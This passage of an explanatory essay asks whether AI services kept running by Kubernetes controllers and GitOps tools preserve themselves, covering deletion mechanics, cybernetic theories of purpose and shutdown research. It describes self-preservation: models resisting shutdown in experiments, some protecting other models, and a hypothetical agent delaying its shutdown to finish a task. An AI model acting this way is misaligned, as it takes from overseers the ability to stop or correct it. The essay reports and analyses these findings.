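The philosopher David Chalmers would accept that the individual can survive that switch. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he identifies the individual with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains his comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though many machines around the world implement it. Jonathan Birch, whom Beckmann and Butlin are answering, thinks that a transcript and similar weights are too weak a link between one step of a conversation and the next, and calls the persisting speaker an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) is more permissive and suggests that two models with different weights might carry the same character if their dispositions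 were similar enough.

Chalmers's view and the virtual-instance view differ on whether an individual survives a change of model, but on both views it survives only if its conversation does. An agent system that erases its conversations on restart therefore ends the individual on either view, even though Kubernetes reports that all replicas are healthy.

The choice of definition can also affect how a model responds to the prospect of being replaced. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on plain statements about what "I" refers to, such as the weights or the running process, then proposed shutting each model down and giving its work to a substitute. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74% of responses when the substitute was an identical copy and in 18% when it was an unrelated model. For models trained to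 identify with the running process, the figures were 11% and 5%. The questions were hypothetical and no model had the means to resist, but the results show that whether a replacement counts as survival can depend on the definition used.

Kubernetes restores a role that operators can give to an unrelated model with no memory of the old one, so the role doesn't match any of the philosophical candidates for the "self". If the self is the process, every restart ends it. If the self is the weights, it survives because someone stored them in a file, and it would survive even if the controllers never restarted the service.

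## Why does a deleted service come back, and what removes it for good?

Suppose the company decides to withdraw the chatbot. Its engineers keep a description of the service in a Git repository, and Argo CD applies that description to the cluster. An engineer can try to remove the service at five levels: the serving process, the pod, the number of replicas, the Deployment, and the description in the repository. At any level, the attempt fails if a controller still has a record that specifies what the engineer removed.

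### Killing processes and deleting pods

The kubelet restarts a killed process. The ReplicaSet controller replaces pods that are "deleted or terminated for any reason", according to Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*. Deleting all three pods with one command therefore takes the chatbot offline for about eight minutes before it comes back, and repeating the deletion has the same result.

The controller identifies its pods by their labels, short tags such as "app: chatbot". If the engineer takes a pod out of service by removing its label, the controller stops counting that pod and creates a replacement, but the unlabelled pod keeps running, so there are more copies than before. Engineers sometimes do this on purpose to examine a misbehaving copy.

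Deleting the ReplicaSet fails as well, because the Deployment controller creates a new one.

### Setting the number of replicas to zero

The engineer now changes the desired number of pods, d, from three to zero. The controller finds three pods and computes

d − o = 0 − 3 = −3,

so it deletes all three and creates no replacements.

According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, an autoscaler stops adjusting a service if someone sets its replica count to zero while the autoscaler's minimum is above zero. An autoscaler with a minimum of three replicas, which by default checks the service every 15 seconds, therefore leaves the service at zero until a person changes the replica count or the minimum.

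Other controllers may have no such exception. GitLab, which makes software for hosting code, supplies a controller that manages its product on Kubernetes. When someone set a replica count to zero by hand, this controller used to reset it to the number in its template, which interfered with shutting down components for a backup. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* records the change that made the controller stop overriding those zeros.

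Re-applying the description file also undoes a manual scale-down to zero if the file specifies three replicas. Kubernetes recommends leaving the replica count out of the file when an autoscaler manages it, and re-applying the file then leaves a manual zero in place. Flux's *Selective drift correction with ignore rules* (2026) announced another solution. Operators list the fields that Flux should leave alone, and Flux corrects everything else.

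Even if the zero holds, the Deployment still exists, and anyone with permission can bring the chatbot back by editing one number.

### Deleting the Deployment

Deleting the Deployment normally deletes everything under it. Kubernetes tracks what belongs to what through owner references, which are links stored in each record. Each of the chatbot's pods links to the ReplicaSet, which links to the Deployment. A controller called the garbage collector follows these links and deletes records whose owner is gone. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* calls this cascading deletion.

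The cascade can run in two orders. In background deletion, the default, the API server deletes the Deployment immediately, and the garbage collector then removes the ReplicaSet and the pods. In foreground deletion, the Deployment stays visible, marked as being deleted, until the garbage collector removes the records that depend on it. Either way, the ReplicaSet controller does not replace the pods, because the record that specified three of them is gone or being deleted.

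The engineer can also switch the cascade off and delete only the Deployment. Records that lose their owner this way are called orphans. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* demonstrates this with a web server, whose pods keep running after the deletion. The orphaned ReplicaSet still specifies three pods, so its controller replaces any that fail. If the engineer then deletes the ReplicaSet, again without a cascade, the pods become orphans. Their kubelets still restart crashed containers, but nothing replaces a pod whose machine fails.

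A new ReplicaSet that selects the same labels can also adopt orphaned pods, and it does not check that they match its own template. If the company later launched a new chatbot under the old label, pods still running the old model could count towards its three replicas.

### Deleting the description in the repository

Without GitOps, deleting the Deployment and its dependents would stop the chatbot and keep it stopped. With Argo CD, the result depends on settings described in its *Automated Sync Policy*. If self-heal is on, Argo CD detects that the Deployment in the repository is missing from the cluster and recreates it, usually within seconds.

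If self-heal is off, the deletion normally lasts until someone commits a new version to the repository, because Argo CD applies each version only once. After a new commit, it compares the whole application with the cluster and recreates the missing Deployment, even if the commit only changed a setting for some other program. The chatbot could be gone for three weeks and return a few minutes after a colleague's unrelated change.

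The engineer might therefore delete the description from the repository instead. By default, this has no effect on the running chatbot. As a safety measure, Argo CD does not delete resources that have disappeared from the repository unless operators turn on a setting called pruning. The Deployment stays in the cluster, and the ReplicaSet controller keeps replacing its pods. Flux requires operators to choose whether it prunes.

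The table shows the result of each attempt. In this example, Argo CD applies new commits automatically and the file specifies three replicas. The same application also includes other programs, so Argo CD's safeguard against deleting everything does not apply.

| Attempt | No GitOps tool | Argo CD, self-heal and pruning off | Argo CD, self-heal and pruning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | kubelet restarts it | kubelet restarts it | kubelet restarts it |
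| Delete a pod | ReplicaSet controller replaces it | ReplicaSet controller replaces it | ReplicaSet controller replaces it |
| Set replicas to zero | holds | holds until the next commit | Argo CD restores three |
| Delete the Deployment | holds | holds until the next commit | Argo CD recreates it |
| Delete the description | no repository | chatbot keeps running | holds |

With pruning off, the engineer has to delete the description and then the Deployment. If the Deployment goes first, a commit made between the two steps could bring it back.

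Some companies have a level above the repository. Argo CD keeps an Application record for each application, which identifies its repository and cluster. According to Argo CD's *App Deletion*, the delete command removes both the record and the running service unless the engineer chooses to delete only the record. Another record, the ApplicationSet, can generate many Applications from one template, such as one per cluster. According to Argo CD's documentation, deleting an ApplicationSet also deletes its Applications and the services they deployed, unless operators have chosen to preserve the services.

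To remove a service for good, an engineer has to find and delete the highest-level record that any automatic process still reads. If deletion is set to cascade, the controllers then remove everything that depends on that record. They reverse faults and partial deletions, but they carry out an authorised change at the top level just as automatically. "Authorised" means only that the account making the change has permission, so a court order to withdraw the chatbot would have no effect on the cluster until someone with that permission acted on it.

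### Finalizers and disruption budgets

Even a deletion at the right level may not finish immediately. Kubernetes' *Using Finalizers to Control Deletion* (2021) warns that an object users think they have deleted may still exist. The usual reason is a finalizer, an entry in the object's record representing a condition that must be met before Kubernetes can delete the object.

Suppose the agent that handles a firm's invoices keeps its notes on a persistent volume, and an engineer tries to delete the volume while the agent's pod is using it. According to Kubernetes' *Finalizers*, the API server accepts the request and marks the volume with the time of deletion. But a finalizer protects volumes that are in use, so the record stays in a "Terminating" state until the pod stops using the volume. Kubernetes then clears the finalizer and completes the deletion.

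A finalizer can delay a deletion but cannot reverse it. Once the API server has accepted the request, nobody can cancel it or add another finalizer to extend the delay. If someone has already uninstalled the controller that should clear a finalizer, the record stays in Terminating until a person removes the finalizer by hand. The Kubernetes documentation advises against this unless that person has done the clean-up another way. For example, a finalizer may ensure that a controller cancels a rented machine outside the cluster, and removing the finalizer early could leave the machine running with no record of it in the cluster.

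Disruption budgets can also look like resistance to removal. A budget limits how many replicas planned work can take down at once. Suppose the chatbot's budget requires two of its three replicas to be available, and an administrator wants to restart the machines one at a time to update them. The administrator drains the first machine by asking Kubernetes to evict its pods, and the ReplicaSet controller creates a replacement elsewhere. Until the replacement has loaded the model, Kubernetes blocks the eviction of a second replica. With default settings, the administrator would wait about eight minutes. If no other machine has four free GPUs, the replacement can't start, and the second drain stays blocked until someone adds a machine.

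A broken service can also block maintenance. By default, a node drain may have to wait for an application's pods to become healthy, which never happens if the application is a chatbot whose pods are stuck in a crash loop. Kubernetes' *Disruptions* recommends a setting that lets administrators evict unhealthy pods without waiting.

The budget applies only to evictions, such as those that occur when a machine is drained for routine maintenance. An engineer who tried to remove the chatbot by draining its machines could therefore be blocked. Deleting a pod or a Deployment bypasses the budget, so the owner can still remove the chatbot by deleting its Deployment.

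### What deletion leaves behind

Cascading deletion follows owner references and ignores labels. The company might also run a nightly job that loads the same model and summarises the day's conversations. The job has its own record, with no owner reference to the Deployment, so it will still run every night after the Deployment is deleted, even if both records have the label "chatbot".

Owner references also don't work across namespaces, the sections into which operators can divide a cluster, and a copy of the chatbot in another region usually runs in a different cluster. Someone has to delete that copy separately, or delete a record such as an ApplicationSet that covers both clusters. Companies keep copies in several regions so that a failure in one doesn't take down the rest. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that in October 2025, customers with replicas of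 their database tables in other regions could still use them while the service was failing in Northern Virginia.

The weights also survive, because they are stored outside the cluster. If the operators packaged them as an image, machines that once ran the chatbot may still have copies on disk. The kubelet checks for unused images every five minutes, but normally deletes them only when the disk is fuller than a set limit, starting with those unused the longest. Operators can set a maximum age to remove old images sooner.

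Backups can bring back a deleted service. A backup of etcd from before the deletion still contains the Deployment record. If operators restore it after a disk failure, the controllers will read the record and start three pods, although nobody specifically asked for the chatbot. A Git repository also keeps the deleted description in its history, and reverting the wrong commit would restore it.

Agents may leave things running outside the cluster, such as rented sandboxes. Mastouri and colleagues studied deployed agents and found 22 systems that create sandboxes or other resources that cost money. In 14 of them (64%), a kill would leave these resources running, because the systems either had no code to release them or released them only during an orderly shutdown, which a kill skips. The researchers judged this from the systems' files and did not test it, because the resources required paid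 accounts. The figure applies only to kills, and the grace period in an ordinary pod deletion may be long enough for some of the 14 to clean up.

The researchers found six repairs, in five projects, that make the system look for leftover resources and release them when it next starts. This works after a crash, but a permanently removed system never starts again, so a person or a separate program has to find the leftovers. More generally, Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that stopping an agent does not necessarily stop work it has already started, delegated to another agent or scheduled for later.

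### When people have to suspend the automation

Automatic repair can also get in the way of people trying to fix or change a system. The AWS outage in October 2025 included two such failures.

The first involved DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and AWS updates those addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers that should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the plans. Each Enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force.

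Just before midnight Pacific time on October 19, one Enactor was unusually late. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, its check was out of date, and it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another Enactor was then clearing out old plans and deleted the one that had just been applied. This removed every address for the service in that region and left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair the records by hand. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and had restored all the addresses after about two and a half hours.

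The second failure came later that morning, in the load balancers that spread customers' requests over many machines. An automatic system checks the health of these machines and takes failing ones out of service. New machines were joining before their network connections were ready, so they failed a check, passed the next one and failed again. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the system began to remove whole groups of machines, including healthy ones. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., once the underlying problem was over.

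In this second case, engineers restored the service by suspending the automation. AWS also switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, but its summary lists that step among the changes it made because of the outage, to prevent a repeat until it had fixed the bug. The summary is good evidence that people sometimes have to stop an automatic system before the service can recover. It doesn't show that the automation interfered with the engineers' repair of the DNS records, since by then the Enactors could no longer apply anything.

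GitOps tools let engineers pause automatic syncing. Flux has a "suspend" field that, while set, stops it from applying new changes or reversing manual ones. Argo CD will not roll an application back to an earlier version while automatic syncing is on, so an engineer has to turn it off first. If an ApplicationSet manages the application, changing the setting on the application itself has no effect, so the engineer has to change it through the ApplicationSet.

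Deleting a service while Flux is suspended removes it only temporarily. If an engineer suspends Flux and deletes the chatbot's Deployment, the chatbot stays offline until a colleague resumes Flux, which then recreates the missing Deployment.

### Services that stop unless someone renews them

A Deployment has no end date. If everyone at the company forgot about the chatbot, the controllers would keep it running as long as the machines were available. Engineers can reverse this default, so that a service stops unless someone acts to keep it running.

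The simplest way to stop a service for good is to give it a time limit. A Kubernetes Job runs a task and then stops, and operators can set a deadline after which Kubernetes ends the Job's pods even if the task is unfinished. The limit has to be in the Job's record, since the kubelet would restart a program in a Deployment that shut itself down. The drawback is that an agent still working at the deadline loses whatever it has not saved.

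A lease suits services that have no natural end. The lease might allow the chatbot to run for 24 hours, after which a controller would remove it unless someone had renewed the lease. Permissions can work the same way. If the chatbot's credentials for reading customer data expire every day, it loses access unless someone renews them, even if its process keeps running.

Shorter leases end an abandoned service sooner but cause more accidental stops. Suppose that each renewal has a probability p of failing, perhaps because the person responsible is ill, and that a lease lasts T hours. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the expected number of accidental stops per year is roughly

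p × 8,760 / T.

With p = 0.001 and a 24-hour lease, that is about 0.37 stops a year, or one every two to three years. With a one-hour lease, it is nearly nine a year. Starting each renewal early enough to allow a second attempt would greatly reduce these numbers if the failures were independent, but in a large outage they are not.

The AWS outage shows what can happen when many leases lapse together. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines, uses a lease for each physical server. Management programs renew these leases every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, leases across the region gradually ran out. After it recovered, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries added to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming requests and restart some of the management programs. The last servers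 regained their leases about three hours after the DNS repair.

During this outage, AWS stopped placing new virtual machines on servers whose leases had expired, but left the existing ones running. A lease meant to end an AI service by default would have to shut down the running copies. If renewing such leases had depended on DynamoDB that night, the database fault could have shut down every AI service in the region that used them.

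Expiry doesn't always stop a service, either. In Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, an automatic process replaces a machine whose credentials have expired so that the service can keep running on a new one. During the outage, credentials expired but the replacement machines couldn't start, which left some customers' clusters stuck partway through the change. AWS finished restoring them more than 25 hours after the DNS repair.

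A lease ends the chatbot only if its expiry takes effect at the top level. If expiry deleted only the Deployment, Argo CD with self-heal on would recreate it from the repository. Engineers tired of daily approvals might also write a script to renew the lease automatically, and the chatbot would then keep running for as long as the script did, even if everyone had forgotten about it.

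## Is restoring a service the same as self-preservation?

A chatbot that comes back after every crash, and keeps coming back until someone deletes the right record, looks as if it is preserving itself. The argument that it really is doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system preserves itself if it returns to running after many kinds of disturbance.
2. A cluster, together with the services on it, returns to running after many kinds of disturbance.
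3. Therefore, a cluster with its services preserves itself.

The second premise is true as long as the stored description survives and the service has working hardware to run on. The first premise is harder to defend, because many things return to an earlier state without preserving themselves in any ordinary sense. The word "itself" is also a problem, because other programs restore the chatbot.

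### Purpose as feedback

The first premise resembles an early idea in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tried to define purpose using only what an outside observer can detect, namely what affects an object and how the object affects its surroundings.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" separates active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy for what it does, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its movement has no final condition, even though people make clocks for a purpose.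 Some purposeful behaviour is controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal corrects the object's course. The paper calls this kind "teleological", the philosophers' word for explanations in terms of ends.

A reconciliation controller fits this description closely. Its distance from the goal is d − o, the desired number of pods minus the observed number. It is also prone to a fault that Rosenblueth and colleagues described, in which badly damped feedback makes a machine overshoot. They compared this to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. A controller would also overshoot if it recounted pods before its records had caught up, because it would create too many.

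Even so, the feedback gives the controller a different goal from the one the argument needs. On the 1943 account, the controller's purpose is to match the record, which keeps the chatbot running only while the record specifies a chatbot. The chatbot is more like the thrown object, because the kubelet starts it and the dead process does nothing to restart itself.

### Taylor's objections

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought that these definitions covered far too much. He noted that the 1943 paper counts any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, so a motionless stone on a beach "behaves" each time a wave passes. He also complained that the paper defines a goal as a "correlation" with another object but never defines correlation, which ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way.

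Taylor also raised an objection that matters more for clusters. He suggested that it is difficult to identify the goal of an inanimate object's behaviour without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with the torpedo hitting a ship, but also with less fuel in its tank. An observer who picks hitting the ship as the goal probably does so because they know why people build torpedoes. Similarly, the controllers that restore three pods also increase the company's electricity bill, but nobody thinks that this is their goal.

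The claim that a cluster has a goal is easier to defend than the same claim about a torpedo, because the cluster's goal is stored as a number in the spec field. Anyone with permission can change that number and watch the cluster's behaviour change with it, whereas changing the price of electricity has no similar effect. An observer can therefore identify the goal without guessing at anyone's intentions. But a person chose the number, or the rule by which an autoscaler sets it, so the purpose still comes from outside the cluster.

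Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, remarking that there was "little, if anything, in our paper to which he does not emphatically object". In his rejoinder, Taylor proposed his own account, in which a purposeful agent desires some result and believes that its behaviour will bring it about. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

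Someone using the words loosely could say that a controller "believes" there are two pods and "desires" three. Both would be about the number of pods, and the controller would have no belief or desire about its own survival. A restart would also not be evidence that the chatbot has any beliefs or desires.

Falk defended the feedback account against Taylor in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution* and used evolution to explain how feedback systems arise in nature. In a cluster, by contrast, engineers designed the feedback loops to keep other people's programs running.

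### Marbles and pendulums

A marble in a bowl poses a simpler problem for the first premise. If it is pushed in any direction, it rolls back to the bottom. Bedau uses this example in *Goal-directed systems and the good* against theories that define goals by a return after disturbance. The marble passes their tests because it can reach the bottom from many starting points and corrects for every push, but it has no goal.

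The natural response is that a marble is too simple. Defenders of these theories, above all the philosopher Ernest Nagel, proposed extra conditions that would exclude marbles and pendulums but keep animals and guided missiles. Bedau meets each condition with a new example. For a system that must depend on at least two independent variables, he hangs a pendulum from a rubber band whose length varies with the temperature. For one that must have two independent restoring forces, he gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes a genuine case, because the kidneys and muscles of mammals together keep the blood at about 90% water and each responds to it separately.

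Another proposal requires the causal link between the disturbance and the correction to be complex and indirect. In response, Bedau describes an absurd apparatus with one pendulum hanging from another, an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The apparatus meets the requirement, but it has no more of a goal than the marble does.

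Bedau's examples show that complexity alone does not turn a return to equilibrium into the pursuit of a goal. A Kubernetes cluster has many control loops, but it is therefore doubtful that adding more would eventually produce self-preservation. The examples don't rule out that some particular kind of complexity would.

He himself proposes that goal-directed behaviour must be of value to something. A marble in a bowl becomes part of a goal-directed system when people use it to check whether a table is level, although its physics has not changed. The governor that regulates a steam engine's speed is goal-directed because it benefits the people who use the engine. By this test, restarting the chatbot is also goal-directed, because it benefits the company and its customers.

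On Bedau's view, the restart counts as *self*-preservation only if the chatbot benefits from it. He requires a beneficiary to have interests of its own, which don't depend on what anyone else wants from it. He thinks plants have such interests but the whirlpool in a draining bath does not, even though it needs a constant supply of water to continue. He admits explaining the difference would take a theory of value, which he doesn't provide. His test therefore leaves open whether a language model has interests, and restarting one doesn't settle the question.

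### Convergence without a mind

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* counts the ball in a valley as a real but weak example of an optimising system. Flint defines such a system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed along the way. The definition does not mention desires, and Flint sets aside the question of whether optimisation requires intentions.

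One of the essay's main examples of an optimising system is a tree, which may grow a new trunk even after someone cuts off its branches or cuts it down at the base. A satellite is not an optimising system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. A rock on a beach is not one either, because although it tends to remain a rock, it does not tend to become one from a wider range of configurations.

Most computer programs fail the test too. An engineer who overwrites a variable in a running web server will probably crash it. Flint's exception is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. It reaches the same answer even if someone changes the guess halfway through.

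The loops that maintain the chatbot have the same property. Let c be the largest number of replicas that the working machines have room for. If the control plane is running and can read the record, the number of running pods settles at

o = min(d, c).

With d = 3 and c = 5, the cluster ends up with three pods whether it starts with none, two or five. With c = 2, it ends up with two, and the third waits for hardware. The starting number isn't in the formula, so killing pods has no lasting effect. But if the cluster loses its records and has no backup, it leaves the basin and no longer returns to three pods. Flint says that an optimising system "dies" when something pushes it out of its basin.

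The essay also measures retargetability, which is how easily a small change can give a system a new target. Nobody can make a ball roll to a different part of a valley by changing one tiny detail. Making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. In a cluster, an engineer only has to change d from three to zero, and the loops will remove the chatbot as reliably as they restored it.

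This describes the cluster accurately, but it doesn't make the first premise true. The cluster optimises for whatever the record specifies, so someone can direct it towards its own absence by editing one number. A system that preserved itself would presumably be harder to redirect in this way. Animals can act against their own survival, but usually not because of such a simple change made by someone else.

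### What restores the service?

The argument might be stronger with the narrower first premise that a system preserves itself if it returns to running *through its own activity*. This excludes the marble, because gravity and the bowl return it to its place. It also requires us to identify which system is active when the chatbot restarts.

Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation, Representation* distinguishes three kinds of system that would run down if left alone. An example of the first is a chemical reaction that continues only while a laboratory pumps in fresh chemicals. An example of the second is a candle flame, whose heat keeps the temperature high enough for burning and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away waste. Bickhard calls this second kind of system self-maintenant because it contributes to the conditions it needs.

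The third is a bacterium that swims while the sugar concentration is rising and tumbles when it is falling. The flame has only one way of maintaining itself and goes out when the wax is used up, but the bacterium can switch between two, depending on its surroundings. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance because the bacterium maintains its own ability to maintain itself.

The chatbot is like the chemical reaction because outside systems keep it going. The ReplicaSet controller and the kubelet do the job of the pumps, and nothing in the chatbot's answers restarts a crashed copy. A program with a liveness probe is a small exception. It helps keep itself running by responding to the probe, but only because someone added a check that would otherwise shut it down, and it can't help once its process has died.

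In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela drew a related distinction between autopoietic, or self-producing, systems and allopoietic ones. An autopoietic system consists of processes that make the components they depend on and separate the system from its surroundings. A living cell, for example, makes the enzymes that run its chemistry and the membrane that encloses it. An allopoietic system, such as a car factory, produces something other than itself.

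A chatbot is allopoietic, meaning that it produces something other than itself. The text it produces doesn't build the GPUs, rewrite the weights or restart the server. Maturana and Varela also denied that self-production gives a system a purpose. They regarded purpose as something an observer adds when describing a living thing. So even if a service did produce all its own parts, their theory would not imply that it was trying to survive.

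### Drawing the boundary around the whole cluster

A defender of the argument can reply that this defines the self too narrowly. An animal preserves itself even though its heart doesn't repair or feed itself. If the system is the whole cluster, including the controllers, the machines and the chatbot, then it contains both what does the restoring and what gets restored. Flint's essay offers some support for this reply. Flint argues that asking which part of a system "really" does the optimising often has no answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

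The components of a cluster restore one another, as when a kubelet restarts a crashed API server. The cluster also changes its behavior with conditions, and cuts back on evicting pods when many machines seem to have failed at once. This is at least a little like the bacterium's switch between swimming and tumbling.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) recounts the philosopher Hans Jonas's objection to cyberneticists who attributed purpose to self-steering machines. Jonas considered a ship whose pilot is replaced by a servomechanism, a device that steers by feedback. A cyberneticist would say the purpose belongs to the ship and the device together. Jonas thought that the purpose had been the pilot's own, and that calling the new assembly purposeful left the purpose unexplained. A pilot who merely follows orders is acting like a robot, and the purpose belongs to whoever gives the orders. A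 controller that follows a Deployment record is in the same position as this pilot, and its orders come from the human operators.

Drawing the boundary around the whole cluster also doesn't show that the chatbot preserves itself, even if the cluster does. An animal dies without its heart, but a cluster keeps running without the chatbot. Bickhard, in *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, holds that a part has a function in a system if it helps to maintain the system. By that test, pumping blood is a function of the heart and making the sound of a heartbeat is not. The chatbot's answers do nothing to keep the control plane running, so, like the sound, they are not a function within the cluster.

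It is also doubtful that the cluster is large enough to count as maintaining itself. Its most obvious dependence, on electricity, is a weak objection, since a flame depends on oxygen and a bacterium on food. Bickhard points out that self-maintenance is always relative to a class of environments, and Flint likewise allows an analysis to assume an outside source of power.

Hardware is a better objection. A bacterium turns its food into new parts, while a cluster can only move work away from a broken machine. Suppose the cluster has 20 machines, each with a 10% chance of breaking permanently in any year, and nobody replaces them. After t years, about

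20 × 0.9^t

machines are left. After 18 years that is three, the number the chatbot needs. From then on, each further loss would permanently remove a replica.

In a cloud, a control loop can request another machine from the provider. This resembles Bickhard's imaginary flame, which looks for a new candle when its own burns low. If candles are part of the flame's environment, perhaps spare machines are part of the cluster's. But the supply of machines lasts only as long as people build, install and pay for them, and the loop can't do any of that. People also have to fix the software's bugs.

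Flint uses a building site to illustrate the larger boundary. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back the next day, so the site as a whole tends towards a finished house. To treat the site as one closed system, Flint includes the builders' food and sleeping quarters. A closed system that kept the chatbot running for decades would likewise have to include technicians, chip factories and power stations. That system could plausibly maintain itself, but people with their own reasons would do much of the maintenance, so it would be strange to say that "the AI preserves itself".

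Some critics of cybernetics saw another difference between organisms and machines. According to Nahas, the philosopher Georges Canguilhem argued that a living thing can create new targets for its own regulation in response to its environment. His student Gilbert Simondon argued that stability is only a means for an organism, which may have to give it up and build new internal structures. An autoscaler also changes a target when it raises d from three to six in heavy traffic. But it follows a rule that people wrote, within limits they set, and it would follow that rule even if doing so shut out the chatbot's customers. The distinction is weaker for software that can rewrite its own rules, as an AI agent with access to its cluster might.

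### Services without a survival aim

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI need not be an agent with long-term goals. It could instead be a large collection of services, each performing a limited task. *The ground of optimization* summarises part of Drexler's case, which is that most economically important AI systems are not built as agents, and that a program that identifies faces in photographs is intelligent in his sense without pursuing any goal in the world.

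Drexler argues that a service with a limited task can be very capable without needing to aim at its own survival. An agent with an open-ended goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't pursue the goal once it is shut down. A service that translates one document gains nothing from existing after it has delivered the translation.

Hosting can produce part of the effect of self-preservation in a program that doesn't aim to survive. The translation task has an end, but the Deployment that runs the translator has none, so the kubelet would restart the program even after it had finished. The service could therefore keep running when nobody needed it, because its persistence depends on the Deployment and not on the program's aims. Running the translator as a Job with a deadline would give the hosting the same limits as the task.

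Hosting doesn't supply the ability to find new ways around an obstacle. Flint compares a ball rolling down a valley with a ball that has a robot to help it. A barrier stops the first ball, but a sufficiently intelligent robot can lift the second one over. Controllers handle the failures that engineers designed them for. If someone deletes the service's description and every record made from it, no controller searches for another way to restore the service. A capable agent that aimed to survive might have copied its files elsewhere beforehand. Drexler's claim therefore still matters for safety, even though a service without a survival aim can be hard to remove.

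Flint places optimising systems between Drexler's two groups, as a smaller class than AI services and a larger one than goal-directed agents. The essay's example of this intermediate class is a tree, but a hosted service would be a better example because a tree isn't an AI system. A face-recognition program running alone is only an AI service. If three replicas of it run in a Deployment, the program and its cluster together become an optimising system, even though the program's code is unchanged.

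### Four kinds of persistence

The word "self-preservation" covers several kinds of persistence, which differ in what keeps the thing going:

- **Durable:** it lasts because ordinary disturbances are too weak to destroy it, and nothing repairs it if they do.
- **Maintained from outside:** it would stop or stay broken if something else didn't restore it.
- **Self-maintaining:** its own activity helps to produce the conditions it needs to continue.
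- **Motivated:** it selects actions because they keep it running.

| | Kind of persistence | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | durable | strong bonds between its molecules |
| Hosted chatbot | maintained from outside | kubelets and controllers |
| Cluster | self-maintaining in its software, maintained from outside in its hardware and power | components that restart one another, and people who supply and repair machines |
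| Bacterium | self-maintaining | its own chemistry, and movement towards food |
| Planning agent | motivated, if it acts in order to stay running | its own choice of actions, usually together with hosting |

The cluster is the hardest to classify. Someone who gives little weight to hardware could reasonably call it self-maintaining without qualification, but anyone who thinks a self-maintaining system must make its own parts would group it with the chatbot.

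The bacterium's movements help it to survive, but unlike the planning agent, it doesn't compare a future in which it survives with one in which it doesn't. It reacts to a signal that usually accompanies food. Bickhard notes that it will also swim towards saccharin, which triggers the same response as sugar. The reaction exists because natural selection favoured it in the bacterium's ancestors.

A frog comes closer to motivation. In Bickhard's example, a frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk at the same moment will most likely give up the fly and jump into the water. It can choose between actions based on the outcomes it expects from each.

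A planning agent can make such a comparison explicitly. Suppose an agent has to finish a report by Friday and finds a message saying that an engineer will shut it down on Thursday. If it delays the shutdown because it predicts that doing so would let it finish, it shows motivated self-preservation as a means to a task. Researchers have tested whether models do this. If the agent saves its draft and lets the shutdown go ahead, its planning gives no evidence of such a motive, and its persistence is the same kind as the chatbot's.

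## Do AI models themselves act to stay switched on?

In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, usually when the shutdown would have interrupted a task. Most of these models always or nearly always complied once the instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. The experiments provide little evidence that ordinary models value their own survival, although some models have protected other models for reasons that researchers can't yet explain.

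A model that resists shutdown might value running for its own sake, in which case it would resist even with no work left to do. It might instead resist because it has to keep running to finish its task. It might also have misread its instructions and believe that the user wants the task finished first, in which case it would stop if it understood what the user wanted.

### Why an agent with a task might avoid shutdown

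The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would have some of the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with almost any goal. Self-preservation is the standard example. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. For a wide range of goals and situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves itself.
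2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation.
3. Avoiding shutdown is one form of self-preservation, so these agents are likely to avoid shutdown.

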